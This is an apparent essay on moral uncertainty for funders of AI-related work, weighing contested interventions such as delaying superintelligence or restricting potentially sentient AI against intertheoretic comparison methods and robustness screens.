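Two AI interventions that mostly affect different things are preventing people from using AI to engineer a deadly pandemic and restricting the creation of AI systems that might suffer. The first is very good on the total view but may be harmful on a suffering-focused view if it keeps space settlement possible. The second is good on the suffering-focused view but may be harmful on the total view if it prevents AI systems with good lives from existing.

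Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. If it survives, the future is worth 1,000 on the total view and contains 100 units of suffering. For simplicity, extinction counts as zero for both value and suffering. The pandemic work raises the chance of survival to 91%. The restriction cuts the suffering in a future where humanity survives to 60 units and lowers that future's value to 995.

| Work funded | Change in expected value on the total view | Reduction in expected suffering |
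|---|---|---|
| Pandemic prevention | +10 | −1 |
| Restriction | −4.5 | +36 |
| Both | +5.45 | +35.4 |

The two interventions pass only when combined. Their combined effect isn't exactly the sum of their separate effects, because the restriction matters only if humanity survives. On the suffering-focused view, the pair is slightly better than that sum, because the restriction also reduces suffering in the additional futures where humanity survives.

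The pair passes on the total view only if the restriction lowers the value of the future by less than about 1.1%. A temporary restriction might meet that condition, but a permanent ban might not, because happy digital minds could account for much of the future's value on that view.

How much a restriction hinders safety work also depends on what it restricts. MINT Research's *AI Welfare* reviews recent work on the tension between AI safety and AI welfare. A rule against deceiving or retraining AI systems could block some of the tests that safety researchers rely on, while a limit on how many copies of a possibly sentient system a company may run commercially could leave those tests unaffected.

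### Delaying superintelligence and speeding it up

Suppose one campaign aims to delay superintelligence by decades, and another aims to bring it forward by removing limits on AI development. The first may be good on the total view and bad on the existing-people view, while the second may be the reverse. If they are equally effective, funding both leaves the launch date unchanged. The two could still have side effects that are good on both views, such as a better-informed public, but these are probably small. A funder would do better on both views by rejecting both campaigns and paying for safety research that would be useful at any launch date.

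The two views can agree on a delay of several years in some cases, and the campaigns are then opposed only over the time beyond that. In Bostrom's models, which consider only existing people, the best delay depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If people also care less about years of life further in the future, the best delay is usually longer, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better than life now.

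Donors on opposite sides can also avoid offsetting each other's donations. Ord notes that they can make a deal even when they plan to give different amounts. If one donor had $10 million for the delay campaign and another had $1 million for the campaign to speed up AI, each could move $1 million to safety research. That would leave $9 million for the delay campaign, and if the two campaigns were equally effective per dollar, the expected launch date would be the same as without the deal.

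## Can value be compared across moral theories?

In the running example, a funder who applies the screen loses a great deal if the exchange rate *k* is near 1 and nothing if it is above 57. An exchange rate is a claim about how much is at stake on one moral theory relative to another. Philosophers disagree about what such a claim would mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could find out.

### Why two theories don't fix a rate

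The numbers for a theory represent how it ranks options, including gambles between them. On the favoured view, the contested intervention C is worth 100, the robust intervention R is worth 5, and doing nothing is worth 0, so R is exactly as good as a gamble with a 5% chance of C and a 95% chance of nothing. On the objecting view, C is worth −10, R is worth 5, and doing nothing is worth 0, so doing nothing is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-third chance of C and a two-thirds chance of R.

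Other numbers represent the same rankings equally well. If *u* represents a theory's ranking, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. For example, multiplying the objecting view's numbers by 1,000 and adding 7 gives −9,993 for C, 5,007 for R and 7 for doing nothing, and doing nothing is still exactly as good as the same gamble.

Under MEC, changing *b* makes no difference to the decision, but changing *a* can reverse it. With 90% credence in the favoured view, C's advantage over R is 85.5 − 1.5*a*, which is positive when *a* is 1 and negative when *a* is 1,000. The objecting view's ranking is the same in both cases, so the funder can't use the ranking to choose *a*.

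*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging values from different moral theories to averaging 9 inches and 14 degrees Celsius. Its example is one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only cultivating virtues does. Neither theory contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because each assigns value to only one of them.

Makins distinguishes this difficulty, which arises when theories are about different kinds of value, from the difficulty of scale. For example, someone may be certain that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but unsure how much more. They are considering only one kind of value, but they still have to decide how to scale each version of the theory.

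### The sceptical case

Edward Gracely (1996) and Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) argued that value can't be compared across moral theories. All three recommended My Favourite Theory, which Gustafsson has since given up.

Particular cases seem to support the view that value can't be compared across moral theories. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* describes an agent who is torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing, and who can kill one person to save several others. Suppose the right answer is to kill only if this would save at least seven people. It is hard to imagine what would make seven the correct threshold instead of six or twelve.

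Even a natural way to compare two theories can have strange results. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Brian Hedden's argument about total utilitarianism, on which total welfare matters, and average utilitarianism, on which average welfare matters. In the example, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve everyone's happiness. If a unit of total welfare counts the same as a unit of average welfare, 6 billion units are at stake under total utilitarianism and half a unit under average utilitarianism. Under MEC, someone should then support the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999% sure of average utilitarianism. If the two theories instead agreed about the stakes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism would determine almost every real choice.

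MacAskill and colleagues reply that people often compare theories without difficulty. It makes sense to say that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights than if they don't, or that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. If the argument from rescaling ruled out every comparison, these remarks would be meaningless.

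A sceptic could answer that people are only comparing ranks, so that Laura has moved stealing further down her list of wrongs. But ranks wouldn't explain why even a modest chance that animals have rights seems a good reason not to order factory-farmed chicken, when ordering it is only slightly better if they have none. Explaining this seems to require comparing stakes. The rescaling argument does show that rankings alone can't supply a rate for comparing value across theories, but it leaves open whether something else about the theories can, such as their explanations of why things have value.

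### Theories with common principles

Tarsney looks for a rate in what theories have in common. Clara is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is valuable too. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and call the amount of beauty that would be worth one hedon, if beauty counts, an aestheton. Clara has credence *p* in the theory that only pleasure counts and 1 − *p* in the theory that both count. The expected value of an option is then

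hedons + (1 − *p*) × aesthetons

Suppose Clara's credence that only pleasure matters is *p* = 0.6, and her remaining credence is in a theory on which beauty matters too. An option that provides 10 hedons then beats one that provides 2 hedons and 12 aesthetons, because the second is worth only 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.8. Clara can make this comparison because both theories give the same account of why pleasure matters and how much. The method can also link theories that have nothing in common. Someone might have some credence in a theory on which only pleasure counts, some in a theory on which only knowledge counts, and some in a theory on which both count. The third theory's exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge then allows value to be compared across the first two.

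The shared principle can be a probability threshold instead of a rule for adding up value. Tarsney describes David, who must decide whether to kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten innocent people. David is unsure whether Thomas is acting innocently, and also whether it is wrong to kill an innocent person who threatens others. Under both theories that David finds credible, an absolute prohibition applies only when the chance of violating it is above 50%. If he is 70% confident that Thomas is acting innocently and, independently, 60% confident in the theory that prohibits killing innocent threats, the chance of violating a prohibition is 42%, so he may kill Thomas.

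Tarsney concedes that groups of comparable theories may turn out to be few and small. MacAskill and colleagues object, more basically, that the method assumes what sceptics deny. Suppose someone has credence in three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth one unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth one unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. These rates can't all hold on a single scale if each good keeps the same value across theories. Tarsney answers that the person needs some further belief that explains why a good's value changes from one theory to another, but a sceptic doesn't accept that anyone needs beliefs about this.

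### How the rate depends on the matching point

A point of agreement between two theories isn't always enough to compare value across them, because they may agree in more than one place. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which favours people who are worse off. In their version of prioritarianism, the value of a life is the square root of the years lived. On both theories, saving two people in identical situations is twice as good as saving one, so it might seem natural to match the theories on the value of saving one person.

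The exchange rate depends on whose life is assumed to have equal value on both theories. If that person is 16 and would live another nine years, saving them is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If the person is 64, saving them is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but only about 0.54 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. (MacAskill and colleagues round 0.54 to 0.5 and get 18.)

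The same thing can happen with the views that divide AI safety funders. Suppose one unit of suffering cancels out one unit of happiness on the total view, but 100 units on a suffering-focused view. C adds about 111.1 units of happiness and 11.1 units of suffering, perhaps by helping humanity to survive. R prevents 5 units of suffering. These effects give the values in the running example if preventing one unit of suffering is worth 1 on the suffering-focused view.

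| | C | R |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the total view | +100 | +5 |
| Value on the suffering-focused view, matched on suffering | −10 | +5 |
| Value on the suffering-focused view, matched on happiness | −1,000 | +500 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, matched on suffering (*k* = 1) | 89 | 5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, matched on happiness (*k* = 100) | −10 | 54.5 |

If a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views, happiness counts for a hundredth as much on the suffering-focused view as on the total view, so the rate is 1 and C is far better. If a unit of happiness is equally good on both views, suffering counts for 100 times as much on the suffering-focused view, so the rate is 100 and C is worse than doing nothing. The funder's credences, the effects of the grants and the ranking on each view are the same in both cases.

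Tarsney discusses a similar case, in which Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some threshold of welfare twice as much weight as people above it. Compared with utilitarianism, the second theory could give more weight to people below the threshold or less to people above it, depending on the reason for the difference. If deprivation is bad in itself, in addition to the unhappiness it causes, people below the threshold count for more. If well-off people can't demand as much of others, people above the threshold count for less.

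A funder can ask the same question about suffering. Someone may hold a suffering-focused view because they think extreme pain is worse than the total view implies, which is a reason to match the two views on happiness. Someone else may hold it because they think happiness is mostly relief from discomfort and has little value of its own, which is a reason to match them on suffering.

If the extra weight has no further explanation, Simone can at least say that people below the threshold count for between one and two times as much as they do on utilitarianism. For the two views in the table, the corresponding range for *k* is 1 to 100. That range includes the break-even rate of 57, so it doesn't settle the choice. But if suffering had less than about 60 times the weight of happiness, C would be the better choice at every rate in the range. On a view where no amount of happiness can outweigh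 the worst suffering, no finite rate would match the two views on happiness.

A range can mean that there is a correct rate and the funder doesn't know it, or that there is no precise rate to know. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* illustrates the second possibility with the latitude of Chile, which is best given as a range from 17 to 56 degrees south. The funder can average over possible rates in the first case but not in the second, because no single rate is correct.

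### A scale that all theories share

MacAskill and colleagues think there can be a correct rate because choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass. If everything in the universe were twice as massive, the ratios between objects' masses would stay the same. Some philosophers think the doubled universe would still be different, because each object has an amount of mass that doesn't depend on how it compares with other objects. If options have amounts of choiceworthiness in the same way, two theories can rank every option and gamble identically and still differ in how much is at stake.

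Suppose a woman who has always thought that her family's welfare matters more than strangers' comes to accept utilitarianism, on which everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that family ties never added any value, so her family matters less than she thought. Or she might conclude that she stands in a similar relationship to all human beings, so strangers matter more than she thought. She would rank her options the same way in either case, but disappointment would fit the first conclusion and a new sense of connection to strangers would fit the second. If she also had some credence in a rival moral theory, the second conclusion would give utilitarianism more influence over her choices than the first.

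On this account, the suffering-focused view with *k* = 1 and the one with *k* = 100 are two different theories. The funder divides their credence between the two instead of looking for a single rate. If they split their 10% credence equally, the average rate is 50.5 and C is still better than R by 9.75. R becomes better if the *k* = 100 theory gets more than about 57% of that credence.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to find the right credences. MacAskill and colleagues suggest relying on intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments, as is usual in ethics, and changing one's existing beliefs as little as possible. These methods can rule out some extreme versions of a theory. For example, it would be very odd to become a prioritarian and conclude that a healthy year for someone in a rich country is worth a million times as much as a utilitarian thinks. But it is much harder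 to say whether 40% or 70% of someone's credence in a suffering-focused view should go to the higher-stakes version, which is the kind of judgement needed here.

Small credences in extreme versions also have a large effect. If the funder gave 1% of their credence in the suffering-focused view to a version with *k* = 1,000,000, that version would add 10,000 to the average rate.

The average can depend on which view the funder holds constant. The calculation above treats the stakes on the total view as known and those on the suffering-focused view as uncertain. Suppose the funder reverses this and thinks a unit of value on the total view is equally likely to count for 1 unit or 0.01 units on the suffering-focused view. On average it counts for 0.505 units, which makes *k* about 2 instead of 50.5. If all theories share a scale, the two calculations represent different beliefs about the stakes,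 and the funder has to work out which they hold.

### Giving each theory equal say

MacAskill and colleagues accept that some theories may not be comparable at all. For these, they propose a decision method in which each theory's influence depends only on a person's credence in it.

An earlier proposal, by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, treats the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst option as equally bad. This gives a lot of influence to theories that sort options into two extreme groups. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best option saves 10 billion lives and the worst forces 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. Lockhart's proposal then treats one lie on the absolutist theory as being as bad as 10 billion lives of agony on utilitarianism. The person therefore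 shouldn't lie to a murderer to save their family, even if their credence in the absolutist theory is as low as 0.000001%.

MacAskill and colleagues instead equalize the variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. The absolutist theory puts almost every option at one extreme or the other, so its variance is large for its range. Equalizing the variance therefore shrinks that theory's range and reduces its influence.

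They also give a more general argument for equalizing variance. A theory on which every option is equally good never affects a decision, so they measure any other theory's influence by how far its values are from being all equal. This distance corresponds to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. An argument based on voting power leads to the same rule. It requires that a tiny increase in someone's credence in a theory improve their decisions by the same amount, by that theory's standards, whichever theory it is.

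In the running example, the values of C, R and doing nothing on the favoured view are 100, 5 and 0. Their mean is 35, and their variance is

(65² + 30² + 35²) / 3 ≈ 2,117

The standard deviation is therefore about 46.0. On the objecting view, the values are −10, 5 and 0, the mean is about −1.67, and the variance is

(8.33² + 6.67² + 1.67²) / 3 ≈ 38.9

This gives a standard deviation of about 6.24. To make the two standard deviations equal, the funder multiplies the objecting view's values by 46.0 / 6.24, so *k* is about 7.4. That is far below 57, and C beats R by about 74. With this *k*, C is better for anyone with more than about 54% credence in the favoured view.

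But the rate also depends on options the funder would never choose. Suppose they could also pay someone to sabotage other people's safety work, which would be worth −1,000 on the favoured view and 0 on the objecting view. Or suppose they could fund a project that would cause terrible suffering, worth 0 on the favoured view and −1,000 on the objecting view.

| Options available | Standard deviation on the favoured view | Standard deviation on the objecting view | *k* | Best option |
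|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, R and nothing | 46.0 | 6.24 | 7.4 | C |
| The same, plus sabotage | 450 | 5.45 | 83 | R |
| The same, plus the cruel project | 42.6 | 432 | 0.1 | C |

Adding the option to fund sabotage changes the best option from C to R, although sabotage is worse than doing nothing on one view and no better on the other. The result also depends on how the funder counts options. If R were split into two identical versions, *k* would fall from 7.4 to 6.8. MacAskill and colleagues solve this second problem by giving each option a size and dividing that size among the option's versions.

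They could avoid the first problem by calculating the variance over every conceivable option, not just the available ones. But nobody knows how C compares with every conceivable option, so they tentatively prefer to use the available ones and accept that adding an option can reverse a choice. They think this is tolerable because the method is meant only for reaching a decision when theories can't be compared, not for measuring how much is at stake.

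Equal variance would clearly fail as a measure of the stakes. Suppose two forms of utilitarianism agree about human welfare, but only one of them counts animals. If 100 humans and 800 animals exist and an animal's life is half as valuable as a human's, the world is worth 100 on one theory and 500 on the other. Any method that gives both theories the same spread has to make humans worth less on the theory that counts animals, even though the theories disagree only about animals. Equal variance can also lead to a plan that is worse on every theory, a fault Gustafsson found in several such rules.

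### Working backwards from what a person should do

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested reversing the usual calculation, so that people start from a judgement about what they should do when they are uncertain and infer from it how the theories compare. If a funder concludes after careful thought that C is the right choice only when their credence in the favoured view is at least 80%, then 0.8 × 95 = 0.2 × *k* × 15, and *k* is about 25.

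MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards. They imagine Kate, who has 80% credence in common-sense views about how she may spend her money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to people in extreme poverty. It seems clear that she should donate, but this seems clear because she can already see that more is at stake if Singer is right. Someone who had no idea how the stakes compared would not have that judgement to start from.

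Stefan Riedener defends a constructivist account, on which comparisons are the result of ideal deliberation about what to do under uncertainty, not facts that people discover. This deliberation follows norms of reasoning, such as changing one's beliefs no more than necessary. The account answers part of the objection, because people can use these norms to make the judgement instead of starting from a bare intuition. It also doesn't require amounts of choiceworthiness that exist independently of anyone's beliefs.

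The main difficulty for a funder is that this kind of comparison depends on who makes it. Someone who has always held the total view and someone who has always held a suffering-focused view could both revise their beliefs as little as possible and still put the two views on a common scale in different ways. The first might keep their beliefs about happiness and the second their beliefs about suffering. They could then make different grants with the same credences in the two views, without either making a mistake.

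### Doing without the comparison

Two other proposals avoid comparing theories at all. In an approach from 2020 that *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* summarizes and prefers, Carr leaves theories out of the calculation. A funder considers how choiceworthy an option really is, whatever the correct moral theory may be, and assigns a probability to each possible answer:

*EC*(*A*) = the sum over every possible value *λ* of (credence that *A*'s true choiceworthiness is *λ*) × *λ*

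This suits people who don't have credences in complete theories, which probably includes most funders. A funder may suspect that C does more harm than good without being able to say which theory would make that true. But they still need to know how large the possible harm is compared with the possible benefit. Suppose they have 90% credence that C is better than R by 95 and 10% credence that it is worse. C then has the higher expected choiceworthiness only if it would be worse by less than 855. If the funder's only reason to think C might be worse is that suffering could matter more than happiness, estimating how much worse it would be is about as hard as estimating *k*.

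Makins replaces the theories' values with the strength of the funder's own desires. For each theory, the funder imagines that it is true and considers how much they would want each option, taking into account everything they care about. They then average the strengths of those desires, weighted by their credence in each theory. Since all the desires belong to one person, they are already on one scale. The method also works for theories that don't assign numbers. For example, the Ten Commandments don't specify how bad lying is, but someone can imagine that lying is forbidden and consider how much they would then want to tell a friend the painful truth about the friend's singing.

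The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that people can't meaningfully compare desires under different suppositions, because a supposition is a standpoint they judge from, not part of what they judge. Makins replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is raining.

A more serious limitation for a funder is that this rate measures how much they care. Suppose two funders have the same credences, but the first cares as much about the 15 units at stake on the objecting view as about 150 units on the favoured view, while the second cares as much about those 15 units as about 1,500. Their rates are 10 and 100, so the first chooses C and the second chooses R. Makins accepts this, because the theory is about how people can best achieve their own aims, and people who reason well can still have aims that deserve moral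 criticism. But a funder trying to find out how much they ought to care about suffering can't learn that from a rate based on how much they already care.

### Which disputes over AI are between theories that share principles

Some of the disagreements that lead to contested AI interventions are much easier to put on a common scale than others.

Value is easiest to compare when two moral views differ only on whether the welfare of AI systems counts. A funder can put both views on one scale by giving human welfare the same value in each. Suppose a rule would cost humans 10 units of welfare and spare AI systems 500 units of suffering. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), a funder with 5% credence that AI welfare counts fully, and 95% that it doesn't count, should support the rule, because the expected gain of 25 units is larger than the cost. The comparison is harder if the rival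 view gives AI welfare a small weight instead of none, because the funder could then match the views on either human welfare or AI welfare. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar choice for a man who used to think that human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare and now thinks they are equally valuable. He could conclude that humans matter less than he thought or that animals matter more, and the two resulting scales differ by a factor of 10.

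The total view and the existing-people view can also share a principle, since the welfare of people alive now matters on both, and they can give it the same weight. This provides a natural exchange rate between the two views in disputes over delaying superintelligence. Suppose that during a one-year delay, 62 million people die whom superintelligence would have saved, but the delay lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. For 8 billion existing people, the lower risk is worth 8 million lives, so the delay is a net loss of 54 million. On the total view, future people count as well. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that a one-in-ten chance of humanity lasting as long as a typical mammal species would mean at least 10 trillion more people in expectation. The lower risk is then worth about 10 billion lives, and a funder with more than about 0.5% credence in the total view should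 support the delay.

MacAskill and colleagues don't see this as a reason to reject the comparison, though many people would. They point out that nobody would reason this way about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. It would have been absurd to conclude that the end of the world wouldn't be so bad simply because this possibility dominated the calculation. MacAskill and colleagues do find it troubling to let tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do, but they see this as a problem for expected value in general.

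Disputes between the total view and suffering-focused views over preventing extinction are harder, because the views count the same things but weigh them differently. The funder may be able to find a range for the exchange rate between the views, and its width depends on how much extra weight suffering gets.

A similar problem arises in the dispute over whether value has an upper limit, which matters for work on better futures. One view is that value grows in proportion to resources, and another is that it levels off. If the views are scaled so that a good life today has the same value on both, a civilization that fills 10²² star systems is worth vastly more on the proportional view. If they are scaled to agree on the value of the best possible future instead, a life today is worth almost nothing on the proportional view.

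Disputes about consent and rights are the hardest to compare. Haggstrom demands majority consent to superintelligence, and Knutsson objects to imposing a risk of extreme suffering, but neither position includes a number of lives that would make up for the missing consent. The same is true of the claim that sentient AI systems have a right not to be deleted. A funder could still compare such a view with the total view if they also had some credence in a third view on which welfare and consent can each outweigh the other. But if they think consent is either an absolute requirement or unimportant, they have no third view to connect the two, and nothing the theories share would give them an exchange rate.

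## Does the comparison problem justify the restriction?

A funder who can't find an exchange rate between two moral views may see this as a reason to support only robust work. Written out, the argument is:

1. Nobody can compare how much is at stake on the moral views that bear on the decision.
2. Without such a comparison, a funder should act only on verdicts that all the views share.
3. The views share no verdict on a contested intervention.
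4. The funder should therefore drop contested interventions.

In the running example, the funder has 90% credence in the favoured view, on which C is worth 100, and 10% in the objecting view, on which C is worth −10. R is worth 5 on both. If the argument works, the funder should choose R, even if C were worth a million on the favoured view.

### Comparing views to some extent

The first premise seems plausible if the only alternatives are an exact exchange rate and no comparison at all. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had similarly treated the welfare of different people as either fully comparable or not comparable at all, although many everyday judgements need something in between.

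Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, gives the example of Nero and the burning of Rome. We can easily accept that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, without measuring anyone's welfare exactly. Sen calls this partial comparability.

The same approach works for moral theories. The funder accepts a range of exchange rates instead of choosing one, and keeps only the rankings that hold at every rate in the range. C's advantage over R in expected choiceworthiness is 85.5 − 1.5*k*. If *k* could be anything from 1 to 20, the advantage is between 55.5 and 84, so C ranks above R. If *k* could be anything from 1 to 100, the advantage is between −64.5 and 84, so the two are unranked.

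| Accepted range for *k* | C and R | C and doing nothing | R and doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | C is better | C is better | R is better |
| 1 to 70 | Unranked | C is better | R is better |
| 60 to 80 | R is better | C is better | R is better |
| 1 to 100 | Unranked | Unranked | R is better |
| Any positive rate | Unranked | Unranked | R is better |

The last row shows complete incomparability, where a funder takes a rate of one billion as seriously as a rate of one billionth and can rank two interventions only when both views agree on the order. The argument works only if the first premise is true in this extreme form, because any narrower range may be enough to rank a contested intervention above a robust one.

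A funder's credences also affect whether a range of rates is enough to rank C and R. If a funder has more than about 94% credence in the favoured view, C ranks above R at every rate from 1 to 100.

Critics could object that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single rate. In an example from Tarsney, a person torn between utilitarianism and a ban on killing may think it wrong to kill one person to save two others, but right to do so to prevent 10,000 agonizing deaths. Even if no exact number of lives marks the change, clear answers still seem to give way to unclear ones at certain boundaries, and it is hard to explain why those boundaries fall where they do.

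The objection is fair, but the exact ends of the range often don't affect the ranking. A funder who accepts rates from 1 to 20 could raise the upper end to 50 and still rank C above R. The ends matter only if there is real doubt about whether they fall above or below the break-even rate of 57.

Two options can be unranked without being equally good. Piggins and Salles (2007) illustrate this in *Instances of Indeterminacy* with an example from the philosopher John Broome. It may be unclear whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge. If they were equally impressive, any church even slightly more impressive than Salisbury Cathedral would be more impressive than Stonehenge, but that could be unclear too.

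C and R are similar when *k* could be anything from 1 to 100. Raising R's value from 5 to 6 on both views would make R better if the two were equally good, but it doesn't put R above C. R would need a value of at least 89 on both views to be as good as C for every *k* in that range. So a small practical advantage, such as being easier to manage, can't settle the choice in R's favour.

The first premise could still be true of some disputes, such as whether building superintelligence requires majority consent. But a funder who can't compare consent with welfare can still compare views that differ only about whether AI welfare counts. As Tarsney points out, someone might believe that duties to family and country are incomparable, and so be unable to say whether to leave a sick relative to fight in a war of national defence. It would be absurd for them to conclude that they can't choose investments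 by expected return. Similarly, being unable to compare one pair of moral theories is no reason to apply a robustness screen to every decision.

### Acting without a comparison

If the favoured view and the objecting view can't be compared, the second premise limits the funder to verdicts that both share. But several other rules need no comparison and still allow contested work. Under My Favourite Theory, the funder follows the favoured view and chooses C. C is also the option most likely to be right. Under the Borda rule, which scores options by their rank on each theory, C gets 1.6, R gets 0.2 and doing nothing gets −1.8. The funder also chooses C if they give the two views equal variance.

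Gustafsson rejects these rules because they can lead to a plan that is worse on every theory than another available plan. But a funder who screens grants one at a time can make the same mistake, so this objection isn't a reason to prefer the screen.

MacAskill and colleagues take a "divide and conquer" approach, in which the right decision rule depends on what information a person has. They compare this with uncertainty about facts. Someone might hold that people should maximize expected value when they can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and choose the option with the best worst case when they have no idea how likely the outcomes are. Similarly, a funder who can't compare two theories can't use MEC for them and needs another rule, but this doesn't show that the rule should be unanimity.

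The funder can also combine rules. Tarsney considers grouping the theories that can be compared, averaging within each group, and then following the group with the highest total credence. Suppose a funder has 45% credence in the total view, 25% in an existing-people view and 30% in a view that forbids building superintelligence without majority consent. The first two can share a scale because the welfare of people alive now counts in both views. Together they have 70% of the credence, so the funder would average them and follow the result. Gustafsson notes that his argument against My Favourite Theory also applies to this rule when no two theories can be compared, because each group then contains only one theory.

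A defender of the second premise could reply that all these rules are arbitrary, and that a shared verdict is the only one a funder can justify to holders of every view. That is a real advantage when a shared verdict exists, but none favours R over C.

### What dominance leaves open

The third premise is true by definition if the comparison is with doing nothing, because a contested intervention is better than nothing on some views and worse on others. But a contested intervention can still be better than another option on every view. If the funder could also support a project worth 50 on the favoured view and −20 on the objecting view, C would be better than that project on both. A package of contested interventions can also be better than doing nothing on every view.

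The biggest gap in the argument is between the third premise and the conclusion. R dominates doing nothing, so a funder who can choose R has a good reason not to leave the money unspent. But C is 95 units better than R on the favoured view and 15 units worse on the objecting view, so neither dominates the other. If a choice were justified only when the two views agreed on it, the funder could not justify choosing either option over the other.

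Tarsney's discussion of charity has the same structure. Suppose someone is unsure whether giving to charity is a duty or just admirable, but is sure that giving more is at least as good as keeping the money. Giving then dominates keeping the money, so they should give. The argument holds until they reach what Tarsney calls the point of all-things-considered uncertainty, where giving more might be a mistake.

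A Wall Street banker who moved their family into a hovel to pay for more deworming treatment might be past the point where dominance favours giving more, because of what parents owe their children. But dominance doesn't favour stopping either, because the wrong to the family might be smaller than the wrong of leaving other people without treatment. A robustness screen would forbid the move as if dominance had ruled it out.

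If C and R are completely incomparable, the funder may be free to choose either, which would make R permissible but not required. A defender of the restriction therefore needs another premise to show that the funder must drop C.

### A duty not to make things worse

The most natural candidate is a special duty not to make things worse on any credible moral view. Choosing C makes things worse than doing nothing if the objecting view is correct, whereas choosing R still improves on doing nothing if the favoured view is correct, although it does less good than the funder could have done. The duty would therefore exclude C, however large its benefits. Many people accept a similar duty in medicine, where injuring a patient seems worse than failing to cure one.

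But moral theories disagree about whether harming is worse than failing to help. Tarsney discusses a similar problem with the idea that a rule for handling moral uncertainty can't demand too much of people. Some moral theories limit how much they demand and others don't, so building such a limit into the rule would settle in advance a question the person is unsure about. A funder who isn't sure that harming is worse would do the same by building a stronger duty not to harm into the screen.

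They could instead give the duty some credence and count it as part of a moral view. The objecting view may already include the duty. If so, the −10 reflects the extra seriousness of doing harm, and using the duty again to justify the screen would count the same harm twice.

The duty's strength is another difficulty. If a large enough benefit can outweigh the duty, the funder needs an exchange rate between benefits on the favoured view and harms on the objecting view, which the screen was meant to make unnecessary. If no benefit can outweigh it, the duty forbids an intervention that would prevent extinction on the favoured view but cause one mild headache on the objecting view. Most people who can compare Nero's enjoyment with Rome's suffering could also compare these stakes.

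The duty would also have to apply to moral uncertainty but not to uncertainty about facts, because the screen allows R even if it has a small chance of backfiring.

### Two other ways to favour R

A defender could appeal to caution instead of a duty. C's lowest value on any view is −10 and R's is 5, so a funder who wants to avoid the worst case should choose R. This argument doesn't seem to need an exchange rate, because −10 is negative and 5 is positive in any unit.

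The worst-case argument for R does need another kind of comparison, because it treats doing nothing as equally good on both views. Suppose doing nothing is really 50 units better on the objecting view than on the favoured view. Adding 50 to all the objecting view's values makes C worth 100 on the favoured view and 40 on the objecting view, while R is worth 5 and 55. C's worst case is now 40 and R's is still 5, so a cautious funder should choose C. Someone who believes the views can't be compared has no grounds for assuming that doing nothing is equally good on both.

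The funder could avoid this problem by looking only at gains and losses relative to doing nothing. The premise would then be that people should leave the status quo only for an option that is better on every view, much like Bewley's inertia assumption. This premise favours R over C only when the status quo is doing nothing. If the funder already supports C, the premise favours continuing to support it, even though the argument was supposed to count against contested interventions.

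### Which views a funder can ignore

The screen also depends on ignoring some views, because almost no intervention would pass if every view with any credence could block it. Tarsney considers this problem and concludes that dominance reasoning can't stand on its own.

Tarsney describes a billionaire who gives $1 million a year to an art museum and is considering funding a health programme in poor countries instead. It seems obvious that there is more reason to choose the health programme, even if nobody has a duty to choose it. But the billionaire can't be certain of this, so strict dominance doesn't apply. Tarsney thinks they should still choose the health programme because, when any view that favours the museum is very unlikely, dominance reasoning is a good approximation of some other method, such as comparing expected value.

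The approximation is useful because people can be confident in its result before they have settled how to handle uncertainty. But it assumes that the stakes on unlikely views aren't enormous. Suppose R is worth 5 on all the views the funder takes seriously and −5 on a strange view with a credence of one in a million. If a unit of value counts equally on every view, the strange view hardly affects R's expected value. To cancel R's benefit, one unit on the strange view would have to count for about a million ordinary units. A funder can dismiss that possibility if they can compare the views even roughly, but not if they believe no comparison is possible.

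A defender can avoid this with a credence floor, which excludes the strange view whatever its stakes. Tarsney mentions the philosopher Nicholas Smith's theory that people may ignore sufficiently small probabilities. A credence floor needs no exchange rate, but it is a further assumption, and the defender must still explain why a view just above the cutoff should get a veto when one just below it gets no influence.

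### When one theory leaves options incomparable

Incomparability can also arise within a single moral theory, which threatens MEC in a different way. To compare two options by expected choiceworthiness, a funder multiplies the difference between them on each theory by their credence in that theory and adds up the results. If the difference is undefined on even one theory, the total is undefined too, however small the credence. MacAskill (2014) calls this problem infectious incomparability in *Normative Uncertainty*.

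Nihilism, the view that no option is better than, worse than or as good as any other, would make expected choiceworthiness undefined in every decision. Less extreme theories can do this too. MacAskill discusses a theory with two values that can't be weighed against each other, such as welfare and the environment. Even a small chance that an option would increase one and reduce the other makes its expected choiceworthiness undefined.

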